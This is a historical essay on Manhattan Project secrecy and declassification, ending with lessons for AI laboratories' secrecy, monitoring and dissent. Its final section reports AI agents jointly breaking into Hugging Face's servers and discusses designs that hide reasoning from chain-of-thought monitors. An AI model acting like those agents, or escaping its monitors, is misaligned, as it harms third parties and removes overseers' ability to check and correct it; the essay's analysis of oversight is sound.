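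The two governments also disagreed about who should act first. Under the American plan, the United States would give up its bombs only after the control system was working. The Soviet Union would meanwhile have to open its territory and stop its own project. Five days after Baruch spoke, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed instead that countries ban atomic weapons and destroy their stocks, and deal with control separately. That would have disarmed the only country with bombs before anyone could check what the others were building. In July the American military tested two more bombs at Bikini in the Pacific. The commission endorsed the American plan in December, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the endorsement had little effect without Soviet consent.

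Baruch's additions, which critics often blame for the plan's failure, gave Moscow an easy reason to refuse, but Stalin would probably have rejected the original report too. The University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* describes Soviet documents showing that he and Molotov followed the talks closely without necessarily believing that an agreement was possible or even desirable. Either version of the plan would have required Stalin to give up his bomb project.

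In 1948 Bohr gave George Marshall, by then Secretary of State, a memorandum proposing that the United States immediately offer full openness on a mutual basis, without waiting for an agreement on weapons. He thought the offer would do good even if Moscow refused, because a refusal would amount to admitting that it lacked confidence in its own cause. Marshall did not make the offer. By June 1950 the Soviet Union had nuclear weapons. That month, about two weeks before the Korean War began, Bohr appealed to the public in an open letter to the United Nations. He asked for an "open world" in which people everywhere could learn about conditions in other countries.

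### If Stalin already knew

Stalin already knew of the project from his spies, so Bohr's approach would have told him little about the weapon. According to Atomic Archive, Bohr was aware that the Russians had known of the project since 1942. Bohr's case depended on telling Stalin what his allies meant to do with the bomb, which stolen drawings could not show. Espionage also made silence more harmful, since Stalin could see that his allies were hiding something from him.

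But spying also weakened Bohr's argument, because Stalin was already getting some of what the West might have offered and so had less reason to open his factories in return. Beria distrusted even his own agents, and Soviet leaders might have taken a friendly approach for a trap. An official approach could also have sped up their bomb project. Stalin gave the project his full support only after Hiroshima, and he might have done so sooner if Roosevelt had told him in 1944 that the bomb would probably work.

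Truman mentioned the weapon to Stalin at Potsdam on 24 July 1945, but this was a poor test of Bohr's idea because Truman did not propose to discuss its control, the part that mattered to Bohr. He said only that the United States had a new weapon of unusual destructive force, and Stalin replied that he hoped the Americans would use it well against Japan. Before the conference, according to minutes signed by Bundy and Makins for a joint American-British committee, officials had considered what Truman might say if Stalin pressed for details, and the suggestion was that he could decline to go further.

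### Inspecting a closed state

Bohr had a technical answer to the objection that nobody could inspect the Soviet Union. He argued that making bomb material took such large and unusual plants that inspectors could find them, "provided only that the right of supervision is guaranteed". Inspectors who could travel freely would hardly have missed the huge Soviet project, but Stalin was most unlikely to grant that right. A paper for the American Joint Chiefs of Staff, which the State Department later published, concluded that no realistic inspection system was yet in sight. Under the Acheson–Lilienthal plan, inspectors would have had less to prove once they found a plant, but they would still have had to find it.

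Stimson replied that waiting would not help. He expected the Soviet state to change so slowly that it would have its own bomb before it became more open, and he thought that demanding reform as a condition of an agreement would cause resentment. This is a good argument against delay, but it does not explain how the agreement would be enforced. Stimson wrote that "the only way you can make a man trustworthy is to trust him", which was a dangerous principle to apply to Stalin.

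Bohr's claim that refusal would embarrass a closed government is also doubtful. Stalin controlled what Soviet citizens read, and he turned down the Baruch Plan without much trouble at home. Bohr could answer that nobody had made the offer he proposed. That offer would also have been hard for the Americans to make, since it meant opening their own military installations when most of the public opposed sharing even atomic secrets.

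Oppenheimer knew of nothing in Stalin's behaviour that gave "any shred of hope" that an early approach would have succeeded. He still thought it would have been worth making, because it might have rid Americans of their "delusions about the effectiveness of secrecy". The private talks that Bohr wanted in 1944 would have carried far less risk than the full openness he called for later. At worst, they might have brought the Soviet crash program forward by about a year, and the American monopoly lasted only four years.

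## What to publish after the war, and under what law

While Byrnes and Acheson worked out what to offer other countries, American officials had to decide what scientists at home could publish. The government had announced the bomb, and much of the project's staff was leaving for universities and companies. Congress still had to pass a law for peacetime.

The government was trying to protect four things: the fact that a bomb works, the physics behind it, the design of the weapon and the industrial know-how needed to make its material. Politicians and reporters often spoke of these as a single "secret" of the bomb.

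### Four secrets

Franck's committee had seen some value in keeping other governments unsure that a bomb would work. Nobody could do so after Hiroshima.

The physics was already widely known. Groves told the Senate Special Committee on Atomic Energy (1945) that other nations could catch up on basic science in about two years if they made a serious effort. Senator Brien McMahon, the chairman, asked whether the government hadn't already published it. Groves answered that if "fundamental" meant only the general principles, people had known them since 1939.

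Groves praised the weapon designers at Los Alamos, but he did not think their work was the "real secret". He said that if he had to repeat the project in another country, he would worry more about making the uranium-235 and plutonium. At Hanford alone, du Pont had more than 10,000 subcontractors. Groves thought at least half of them had needed special know-how, some of which had taken American industry over eighteen months to learn. He estimated that a country working in complete secrecy would need fifteen to twenty years to build a bomb. With open help from the United States, Britain and Switzerland (which made precision machinery), it would need five to seven. He admitted to McMahon that this was a guess, but he thought nobody had a better basis for one.

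| Secret | Groves's estimate in November 1945 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| That a bomb works | None needed | Hiroshima revealed it |
| The physics | About two years to catch up | Soviet physicists had worked out much of it by 1941 |
| Weapon design | No separate figure | Fuchs described implosion to the Soviets in 1945; Washington kept it classified until 1951 |
| Industrial know-how | 15–20 years alone, 5–7 with help | The Soviet Union tested a plutonium bomb in 1949 |

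Groves was right about where the difficulty lay, since the Soviets had the design in 1945 and still needed four years to build a bomb. But he had estimated that even a country with open help would take longer than that. He told the senators that he knew of no nation pursuing the bomb nearly as vigorously as the United States, though Stalin had by then given it top priority.

### Why Groves published a history

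Early in 1944, more than a year before anyone had a bomb, officials began planning how to announce it. According to OSTI's *Smyth and Tolman Committee Reports*, they thought that releasing selected information would make it easier to keep the rest secret. Smyth, Compton and Conant had been thinking about a public account of the project, and that April Groves formally asked Smyth to write one. Smyth worked at Princeton behind barred windows, with an armed guard in the next room around the clock.

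Groves himself commissioned the *Smyth Report* (Groves and Smyth, 1945). Wellerstein (2017) notes that Smyth and Groves gave different reasons for it, though the two do not conflict. Smyth wrote in the preface that citizens were responsible for national policy and had to be informed. He addressed the book to engineers and scientists, who could explain the bomb to everyone else. In the foreword, Groves agreed that the public could have the administrative history and the basic science. But he told readers not to ask members of the project for more, and warned that anyone who disclosed or obtained more without permission risked severe penalties under the Espionage Act. Wellerstein (2012) describes this as "a very delicate game" with openness and secrecy.

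Groves also wanted the report to make clear what scientists could say once the Army used the bomb and reporters began questioning everyone who had worked on it. They could repeat anything in the report but nothing else. He pressed Smyth to name more of the participants, because he thought that people who had received credit would be less likely to breach security.

Stimson hesitated over publication, calling it "a very difficult question" in a diary entry quoted by JF Ptak Science Books (2008), where he also wrote that Groves's decision in favour of it had much influenced him. James Chadwick, who headed the British team, was alarmed when he read the manuscript, but came to think that such a report might be needed to protect "the really essential facts". Smyth recalled that Truman made the final decision just after the bombings, on the advice of Stimson, Bush, Groves and others. The War Department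 released the report on 12 August.

### What the report left out

Under their written rules, Smyth and Tolman could publish a fact only if it was harmless and either helped readers understand the project or was truly useful to scientists. A fact counted as harmless if competent scientists already knew it or could guess it once they knew that the bomb worked, if it had no real bearing on making bombs, or if a team of fifteen, with no more than five senior members, could discover it within a year in a well-equipped college laboratory.

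These rules favoured physics. Groves wanted the metallurgy and much of the chemistry left out because an ordinary scientist could not repeat that work without scarce materials. Wellerstein (2012) points out in *A tale of openness and secrecy* that Smyth barely mentioned plutonium chemistry, although it had been central to the project. Smyth described only one bomb design, the "obvious method" of firing one piece of material at another, and did not mention implosion.

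The historian Rebecca Press Schwartz argues that these omissions led the public to see the bomb mainly as the achievement of physicists. More recently, the writer Elyse Graham called the report a "misinformation coup". Frank von Hippel, in *Smyth's Report Drew Secrecy Lines and Was Not Misinformation*, replied that Groves had openly stated the report's limits. Groves did not hide the censorship, but readers could not tell which parts of the work were missing, so Schwartz's point still holds.

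### Whether it helped the Soviet Union

Soviet translators had a Russian edition of the report in type by mid-November 1945, and a state publisher printed about 30,000 copies. In 1947 Lewis Strauss, a member of the new Atomic Energy Commission, called the report's publication "a serious breach of security". The French nuclear scientist Bertrand Goldschmidt thought the report was invaluable to any country starting atomic work, because it showed which approaches could succeed. He still considered its publication wise, arguing that if the government had said nothing, public demand for information would have led to leaks.

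Groves made matters worse by having a sentence from the original text cut, at a late stage, from the Princeton University Press edition. The sentence alluded to the way fission products poison a reactor, the problem that had stopped the first Hanford reactor in 1944. The Russian translators noticed the difference between the two versions, which drew their attention to the problem. Flerov had reasoned similarly in 1942 from the missing journal articles.

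Kurchatov already had more detailed information from Fuchs, so he probably learned little from the Smyth Report. Its main value to the Soviets may have been that they could give it to thousands of engineers, which they could not safely do with stolen documents. It probably helped them avoid some false starts, but nobody has shown how much time this saved. Groves expected the report to limit what scientists disclosed, but that effect is also hard to measure because nobody knows what they would have disclosed without it.

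### Tolman's committee

The report left most of the project's research secret. Scientists wanted to publish their wartime work, and contractors wanted the Army to release their reports. On 2 November 1945 Groves appointed a committee under Tolman to propose a policy. Its other members were Lawrence, Compton, Urey, Oppenheimer, Bacher and Spedding, the chemist who had produced the project's uranium metal. John Manley, a Los Alamos physicist who later reviewed papers under the system, quoted the committee's findings at length in 1950.

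Tolman's committee reported after two weeks. It did not believe that concealing scientific information could "in any long term" contribute to national security. It accepted that there were probably good reasons for close control if war was likely within five or ten years, but thought this would weaken the country "disastrously" perhaps twenty years later. On this view, the right amount of secrecy depended on how soon war was likely, and physicists could not predict that any better than other people.

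| Class | When to release | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| I | At once | Medical research, including findings from Hiroshima and Nagasaki; fluorine chemistry; elementary reactor theory |
| II | When international events allowed | Nuclear properties of key isotopes; how the production plants worked; theories of weapon efficiency |
| III | After a real reduction in the threat of atomic war | Weapon design; production figures; stockpiles |

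Tolman's committee considered what would happen if everybody had a fact, whereas wartime officials had asked whether a particular person needed it. Under its plan, the head of a laboratory would propose papers for release, a scientist expert in the field would check them against a written guide, and a central office would make the decision.

Groves approved the plan in March 1946, and the first guide went out on 30 March, a few weeks after Army censors had cut the Franck Report. By the end of the year, according to OSTI, the reviewers had declassified about 500 documents. Many scientists outside the project dismissed them as insignificant. The committee's own reports stayed secret until the 1970s, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tolman Reports on Declassification Now Online*. One difficulty, Manley explained, was that officials could not define exactly what was secret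 without giving some of it away.

### Two bills

The Interim Committee had drafted a law before the war ended, and on 3 October 1945 Truman urged Congress to pass it. Atomic Archive's *The May-Johnson Bill* describes the proposed law, which was named after its House and Senate sponsors and would have given a new commission sweeping powers over atomic energy. Groves, Bush and Conant testified that the commission needed these powers. People who broke its security rules could have been imprisoned for ten years and fined $100,000.

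Lawrence, Fermi and Oppenheimer found the bill acceptable, though Oppenheimer had some misgivings. Many scientists at the Met Lab and Oak Ridge opposed it because they thought it would extend into peacetime the military control of research that they had tolerated during the war. They lobbied against it in Washington, and the groups they formed became the Federation of American Scientists. They argued that there was "no secret to be kept", because Soviet scientists could discover the same facts of nature, and that secrecy would delay a rival only slightly and harm American science. Their opposition slowed the bill, and Senator Arthur Vandenberg held it up with a parliamentary manoeuvre.

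McMahon's committee then held its own hearings, at which Szilard blamed compartmentalization for an eighteen-month delay. The committee's scientific adviser, Edward Condon, had resigned from Los Alamos over the same policy. In December McMahon introduced a rival bill.

The two bills differed most on who would be in charge. The May–Johnson bill provided for a part-time commission on which military officers could serve, whereas McMahon wanted full-time civilian commissioners. He also wanted scientists to be free to publish basic research, and he relied largely on the existing Espionage Act to punish people who gave secrets away. Groves asked McMahon's committee for an independent commission rather than Army control, though he added that the War Department would always have a "vital interest" in the bomb.

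In February 1946 the public learned about the Soviet spy ring that Gouzenko had exposed in Canada. Senators rewrote McMahon's section on spreading information into one on controlling it. They kept the civilian commission but added a military committee to advise it. Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act that August. It allowed the death penalty for the worst offenders, although scientists had earlier objected to ten-year sentences.

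### Restricted Data

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a legal category, Restricted Data, which covered "all data concerning the manufacture or utilization of atomic weapons", the production of fissionable material, and the use of that material to generate power. This information was secret from the start unless the Atomic Energy Commission released it, whereas the Army's rules had required somebody to decide that a document was secret.

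The wartime rules had applied to people who worked for the government. Congress did not say whether "all data" included the ideas of people who had never worked for the government, but many readers at the time thought it did, and officials later claimed the power to classify such ideas. The Federation of American Scientists reports that the government last classified privately produced information in 2001, and calls the policy "constitutionally questionable".

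Groves made his best argument for strict control when he told the senators that the United States could stay ahead indefinitely if both sides kept secrets. If only the other side did, he said, it would eventually discover something the Americans did not know. He also hoped that even five to seven years would give governments time to settle their disputes. Manley's difficulty is another argument for a broad law, since Congress could protect "all data" without listing the secrets.

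Opponents doubted that secrecy would gain much. According to TIME, the chemist Irving Langmuir told McMahon's committee that secrecy would not save the United States, because Britain and Russia had already announced atomic programs and France, Sweden and Switzerland had the necessary skills. The *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), known as the Acheson–Lilienthal report, estimated that the information Americans would have to reveal in order to negotiate at the United Nations might save "as much as a year" for a country able to build a bomb in five. Either side could use that figure, since a year mattered much more if war was close.

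Hans Bethe said that the basic idea of the atomic bomb had not really been a secret, but that with the hydrogen bomb "we have a real secret to protect". Strict control is much easier to justify for production methods and new weapon designs, which took years to develop, than for basic science that other countries already had. Congress put both kinds of information in one category and left the commission to separate them.

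### The Philadelphia Story

The physicist William Stephens and eight colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania, four of them faculty members and four graduate students, had already begun to test how much about the bomb anyone could keep secret. They had worked on radar during the war and had not promised to keep the bomb secret. In the autumn of 1945 they held seminars based on prewar papers and the Smyth Report, then turned their notes into a book to show that physicists in any country could do the same.

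In a chapter on bomb design, Park Miller explained how to estimate the amount of material a bomb needs. He described the gun method, and then a way to compress a fixed amount of uranium until it was dense enough to explode, "by means of a spherically symmetrical implosion". Smyth had left implosion out. Miller's description was a simplified account of the Nagasaki bomb's design, which was still classified.

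The publisher's reviewers warned that the War Department might object. The authors held a press conference to denounce censorship, but then sent the department a copy and asked it to confirm that they could publish. Manley and Norris Bradbury, the new director of Los Alamos, saw that requesting specific cuts would tell the authors which passages were right. Bradbury urged the department to say only that the project had not produced the work.

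Groves insisted on removing the section. William Hutchinson of the Declassification Office went to Philadelphia and accused the physicists of having seen secret reports, because they knew the rate of plutonium production and the word "implosion". Stephens replied that the rate had come from Bohr, quoted in the *New York Times*, and that the word was in the dictionary. Hutchinson said that the department preferred to let potential enemies work out the idea, and that if the physicists refused to cut the section, the department would tell their publisher that it objected to the book.

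They agreed, provided that Groves sent a letter saying nobody suspected them of wrongdoing. He declined, saying he did not know enough about the matter.

The Atomic Energy Commission took over in January 1947, apparently without knowing about the agreement. William Parsons, the officer who had armed the Hiroshima bomb, heard about the book over drinks at the university and thought it broke the new law. He suspected that its authors had guessed at the design and then watched how friends from Los Alamos reacted, which he called "a most effective and unfair form of spying". An FBI agent asked Stephens to list from memory the recipients of some 30 or 40 copies. The book finally appeared in late 1948, with the chapter ending abruptly. It was out of date by then, and it attracted almost no notice. One of the students, Robert Vought, had to answer for his part in it at a security hearing.

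Wellerstein, who published the missing pages, thinks that trained scientists can rediscover such ideas but probably can't get very far by theory alone. The authors admitted that they lacked the measurements needed to calculate the amount of material. They had found the idea of implosion within months, whereas Los Alamos had needed about a year of intense work to turn it into a bomb. Their work therefore showed that the idea was easy to rediscover, but not that the engineering was. Groves gained little by suppressing their account, since Fuchs had already given Moscow a much fuller description of implosion. Officials declassified implosion in 1951 so that prosecutors could use it as evidence against Julius and Ethel Rosenberg.

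The Pennsylvania group had agreed to the cut before the Act took effect, so their case did not test the law. A test came in 1979, when the *Progressive* magazine tried to publish an article on the design of the hydrogen bomb by Howard Morland, an antinuclear activist. The Department of Energy, which had taken over the commission's work, declared the article Restricted Data and obtained a temporary court order against its publication. On appeal, the judges doubted that Morland's work could be a secret when he had used readily available information. The government dropped the case before the court could rule on whether the Act applied to a private citizen's deductions.

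## What the episode implies for AI laboratories

Since 2024, several American writers and officials have cited the Manhattan Project as a model for building powerful AI before China does, while others have cited it as a warning. Both sides argue mostly about how fast to build and who should be in charge, but the wartime record is a better guide to secrecy, which AI companies now practise themselves.

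### Calls for a new Manhattan Project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, did the most to popularize the comparison. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, he predicted that the government would act once artificial general intelligence (AI that can do intellectual work as well as people) was plainly close. The leading laboratories would then "voluntarily" (his quotation marks) merge, with the government in control. According to Fortune (2025), he wanted the essay to alert governments and investors as George Kennan's "Long Telegram" had alerted American leaders to the Soviet threat.

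*An AI Manhattan Project is not inevitable* accepts most of his premises, including that much more spending and computing power will produce AGI and that armies will need it. It denies that the government must therefore take over the laboratories.

Late in 2024 the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI its top recommendation. It also judged the two countries to be "neck and neck", with the lead varying by technology, according to The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China*. The original project is a reason to be careful with such judgments. Its leaders feared in 1942 that Germany was ahead, but the German program turned out to be small and far from a bomb.

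*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) examines how to run and protect a national project. It draws on twelve months of work and more than 100 interviews with people including special forces operators, former government hackers, laboratory executives and constitutional lawyers. Its starting premise is that such a project would be hard to set up and secure.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) objected in *Superintelligence Strategy* that a country's attempt to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would typically end in "extreme escalation". If the country lost control of the AI, its rivals would be in danger, and if it kept control, they would be at its mercy, so they would disable the project before it succeeded. The paper calls the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

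The bomb project offers little evidence for or against this. Groves hid it from Germany and Japan, the governments with the most reason to attack it. The Soviet Union knew about it, but was an ally and chose to copy it.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argued that the case for a race to superintelligence undermines itself. Its supporters assume that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that states care above all about survival. But on those assumptions, a rival that saw itself losing might well go to war. Katzke and Futerman also expect a race to make it more likely that people lose control of the AI and that liberal democracy suffers. They describe the situation as a trust dilemma. Unlike in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by cheating whatever the other does, each side would rather cooperate if it could be confident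 that the other would too. Bohr saw the bomb in much the same way in 1944.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) continues this argument and warns that a race could help turn a crisis in the Taiwan Strait into war. If superintelligence would not be decisive, all these objections weaken, but so does the argument for racing.

### The government's use of the comparison

The Trump administration has used the comparison for something much milder than Aschenbrenner's project. In November 2025 the President ordered the Genesis Mission, which is meant to speed up scientific research by connecting AI, supercomputers and the national laboratories. Huxiu's *美国正式启动创世纪计划* (2026), a Chinese report on the program, notes that official descriptions liken its urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project's. In July 2026 the Department of Energy chose 278 projects from more than 5,000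 applications, with universities leading 168, national laboratories 87 and companies 19. This open application process has little in common with the Manhattan Project, which was kept secret from Congress.

In October 2026 President Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force". Il Giornale's *Trump, mossa strategica* compared this to Roosevelt's decision to hand the bomb to the Army and said Trump had left Congress out, at least for now. The following month the Justice Department set up a task force to keep foreign actors and fraudsters from compromising or misusing American AI, according to Novak's *DOJ Launches ‘Super Intelligence’ Task Force Because Apparently We’re Still Doing This*. Aschenbrenner had expected the government to take charge of the laboratories, but neither step did that.

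Some writers reject the comparison altogether. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. In a column published in Arabic, *الذكاء الاصطناعي ليس «مشروع مانهاتن» الجديد*, the economic historian Adam Tooze thinks the memory of Los Alamos makes AI look more serious and more reassuring than it is. He points out that the nuclear arms race did not pose the kind of existential danger people now discuss in Silicon Valley until the hydrogen bomb arrived in the 1950s.

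### What is different now

The government started and ran the bomb project, and it understood the science and technology involved. Mint's *Sam Altman is no Oppenheimer* calls this the most crucial difference between the bomb project and AI. Private companies develop AI, and Tooze stresses that the people in charge are businessmen with enormous conflicts of interest. When the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic called for a slower pace, many people suspected them of wanting rules that would protect their own position.

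Ownership also changes the purpose of secrecy. Groves asked workers to keep quiet for the sake of the men at the front. A company asks its staff to keep its designs from foreign governments and also from competitors, and the staff may find the second request less compelling.

Before Hiroshima, nobody outside the Manhattan Project could learn anything from the bomb, and afterwards they learned mainly that it worked. AI laboratories' products are already in public use, and anyone can question a chatbot and study its answers. OpenAI accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of distillation, which means training a new model on the output of an existing one. The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security* described the allegation in 2025, when DeepSeek had not commented on it.

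AI researchers still publish, although their employers withhold more than they once did. In 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta co-wrote a paper on how to monitor AI models. By contrast, Breit's committee had stopped fission papers from appearing in physics journals by 1942. AI researchers can also resign and say why, whereas security officers forbade Rotblat to discuss his reasons for leaving.

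The most valuable thing in the laboratory has changed too. The Soviet Union had stolen drawings of the bomb but still had to make its own plutonium in reactors. An AI company's equivalent of plutonium is a file of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A thief who copies the file needs only enough computers to run the finished model. The owner still has the original and may not notice the theft.

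### How AI companies restrict information

OpenAI has adopted something close to Groves's rule. The Decoder describes the company's "information tenting", which limits employees to projects they have specific clearance for. While OpenAI was developing its o1 model, code-named Strawberry, project members could discuss it only with colleagues who also had access. The company keeps its internal systems offline unless someone explicitly approves a connection, to protect the model weights, and has introduced biometric entry controls. It also vets its staff more closely, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025), and sped up these changes after DeepSeek released a rival model in January 2025.

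Both accounts come from a *Financial Times* report that quoted unnamed people close to OpenAI. They are good evidence that the rules exist and weaker evidence of how strictly managers apply them.

By 2026 the companies were guarding their model architectures, or internal designs, especially closely, for reasons related to how people check what a model is doing. In late 2024 OpenAI released a "reasoning model", which works through a problem in writing before it answers. Researchers can read this writing, called the chain of thought, for signs of trouble. According to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a *Hindustan Times* reprint of a *Wall Street Journal* investigation, staff at AI companies discussed new designs in the summer of 2026 that could reason for longer while writing less down.

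On 1 September the technology news site The Information claimed that OpenAI's latest model, Astra, used a technique of this kind. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called the reporting "confused", but he too worried about a race to build models that nobody can monitor.

The companies also hide architectures from the outsiders they invite in. That autumn Anthropic agreed to give staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, "employee-like access" to its offices, hardware and internal tools. It told employees to share information with them except in certain categories, including model architectures, which it said had a high risk of leaking. OpenAI ran a pilot that placed researchers from METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, inside the company to assess its safety systems. METR said OpenAI had redacted some of what METR could report.

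A government AI project would go much further. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* describes the sealed rooms where American agencies handle their most sensitive secrets, with thick concrete walls, armed guards and computers that have no outside connection. Few people can enter more than one working area. According to the article, an AI Manhattan Project would probably need even tighter security.

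### Strict compartmentalization

Groves's rule depends on two assumptions, that people can't leak what they don't know and that the work suffers little when they know less. The wartime evidence for the first is mixed, since the rule could not have kept Fuchs from the secrets his own job required. Hardly any evidence supports the second for research, and Szilard's trouble over uranium metal counts against it.

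Compartmentalization suits model weights better than it suited the implosion design at Los Alamos. Most of an AI company's researchers need to run a model and measure what it does, which they can do without a copy of the weights. The company can therefore deny nearly everyone access to the weights and lose little. Los Alamos could not keep its physicists away from the implosion design, because improving it was their job.

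Research ideas are much closer to the wartime case. An engineer can remember the gist of a new architecture and take it to another employer. The Information published its claims about Astra long after OpenAI had tightened its rules. OpenAI had still not publicly identified the source when it dismissed three researchers that autumn. Internal barriers also don't stop a rival from learning from the product itself, as OpenAI says DeepSeek did.

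Compartmentalization is easy to defend for model weights, because it interferes little with work and a single theft would be a disaster. It delays the spread of ideas somewhat, but it also hinders work in ways nobody inside the company can see, because the people who would have used a missing fact don't know it exists. A company that compartmentalized every project would be relying on Groves's claim that the practice makes work more efficient as well as his claim that it protects secrets.

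### Open discussion behind a fence

Los Alamos is the usual example of the alternative to compartmentalization, in which a laboratory keeps its work secret from outsiders but lets its own scientists talk freely. The argument for this approach is that nobody can predict which scientist will need which fact, and that strong external security makes it safe to share them all inside. Free discussion probably did help with implosion, but Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, who both worked at Los Alamos, passed secrets to the Soviet Union.

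An AI company can copy the Los Alamos colloquium but has little chance of copying the site's isolation. The staff at Los Alamos accepted isolation and censored mail because of the war, while people who work for AI companies live in ordinary cities and have friends at other laboratories. The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026) describes employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta who met at private dinners and talked in encrypted chats that September about the dangers of AI.

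Stopping all such contact would also be unwise, because some safety problems involve more than one company. If one company builds models that no one can monitor, its competitors will be under pressure to follow, so a promise not to build them is of little use unless several companies make it. In August 2026 Mikita Balesni, a safety researcher at OpenAI, helped write a proposal for such an agreement. He had to discuss it with people outside the company, and he says he first removed OpenAI's secrets from the proposal and had permission to talk to the outside researcher he sent it to.

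The 1943 agreement between Los Alamos and the Met Lab was too narrow, but it named who could talk and through which channels. OpenAI's staff seem to have had less guidance. Tomek Korbak, the company's technical contact with METR during an investigation that summer, says officials were still working out the rules while it was under way. He and two colleagues later asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety groups.

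The wartime example supports open discussion among the people working on a research problem, and it suggests that a company allowing such discussion should expect to lose some secrets. It gives less support to a national AI project of the kind AI Frontiers describes. Such a project would have a real fence, but if it also kept its laboratories apart from one another, its researchers would work under the Oak Ridge rule without the freedom that made the fence at Los Alamos bearable.

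### Hiding a hazard from the people who handle it

The officers who decided what workers at Oak Ridge needed to know did not understand the danger of enriched uranium in water. Any employer who follows the need-to-know rule can make the same mistake, because the employer has to judge which facts bear on safety.

The reasoning carries over to AI more easily than Groves's claims because it does not depend on anything peculiar to uranium. In July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, worked together to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's researchers investigated by reading the agents' chains of thought. Anyone who does that needs to know how closely a model's notes reflect the reasoning behind its actions, which depends partly on its architecture. An evaluator who is allowed to read the notes but not to learn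 about the architecture could wrongly take a clean record as evidence that the model is safe.

The parallel is also weaker because the missing knowledge about AI may not exist anywhere, in which case openness can't spread it. Korbak, Balesni and Jasmine Wang, another OpenAI safety researcher, feared that new designs would make models harder to understand, even for their builders. By contrast, theorists at Los Alamos understood how water slows neutrons, so the remedy was to send Feynman to explain it.

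The disclosure at Oak Ridge was also limited. Feynman told the engineers about neutrons but did not have to tell them how to build the bomb. A company could similarly tell an evaluator roughly how much reasoning a model does without writing it down, while keeping the design secret. Whether that would be enough depends on details that only the company has, so someone outside its commercial side would have to judge.

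AI companies have more reason to accept this inference than the other four, although the main historical evidence for it is a story that Feynman told thirty years later. The mistake he described is easy to imagine in any organization where the people doing the work are kept apart from those who have the relevant knowledge. Los Alamos got the Army to listen by refusing to vouch for the plant's safety, and an outside evaluator could likewise refuse to vouch for a model if it was not allowed to learn the model's relevant features.

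### Dissent that has to pass through the people it criticizes

Szilard's petition went through official channels in July 1945 and ended up in a secret file. People often conclude from this that dissent fails when it can only be raised through the people it criticizes.

Hostile officials can keep a protest from being heard, but an open channel does not mean that anyone will act on the protest. Stimson had a summary of the Franck Report, and Bard argued with Truman in person, but the plans to use the bomb did not change. Common Dreams' *Those Who Build the Doomsday Machines* concludes that scientists have considerable influence, and therefore a heavy responsibility. In 1945 they had very little influence over the use of the bomb. They gained more influence after the war, when they could lobby Congress openly against the May–Johnson bill.

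AI researchers have far more ways to voice dissent than Szilard had, though their employers have restricted some of them. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI and refused to sign a promise never to disparage the company, which put at risk nearly $2 million in shares he had already earned. OpenAI backed down after press coverage (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). That June he and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns".

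Resignations have since become a common form of protest. In February 2026, according to Scripps News' *AI safety shake-up*, Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI over its plans for advertising and explained why in the *New York Times*. Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, left the same week with a public letter saying "the world is in peril". Their reasons reached the public within a day or so, whereas Rotblat's took forty years.

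That summer staff at the major companies signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to slow AI development so that safety research could keep up. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a post by Wang, who signed the petition, put the total at 1,386 and guessed that this was 8 to 10 percent of all employees at the leading laboratories. The 1945 petitioners were, by a rough count, about an eighth of those who knew what the project was for. Neither figure shows what the rest thought. Compton found out more by ordering a secret ballot, and any AI company could do the same.

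In September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that his own company and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". The Irish Times quotes a colleague who said that Coxon had merely taken the staff's group chat public. Within days Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling for companies to improve their models more slowly. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk quickly agreed. None of Szilard's superiors ever expressed similar agreement with his petition.

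But the Hugging Face break-in had already frightened many people, so Coxon doesn't deserve all the credit. Agreeing in public is also easier than slowing down. OpenAI and Anthropic were both planning to sell shares to the public, feared that an agreement to slow down together might break antitrust law, and faced competitive models from Chinese companies.

The limits of this freedom became clearer a few weeks later, when OpenAI fired Korbak, Wang and Balesni. Investigators suspected them of leaking details of the company's architectures to an outside safety researcher, who denies giving any confidential information to reporters. The investigators asked to see the three researchers' phones and found that some of them had set their messages to disappear. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the company's oversight bodies, the three denied being the source of The Information's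 story and said it had damaged their own efforts to get companies to limit such designs. Balesni believes that OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*).

OpenAI denies this. In a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026), its research leaders said the three had broken clear policies on sensitive information and that the company does not dismiss people for raising concerns. They referred to a breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter" but did not describe it. They also said OpenAI was completing contracts with outside safety assessors.

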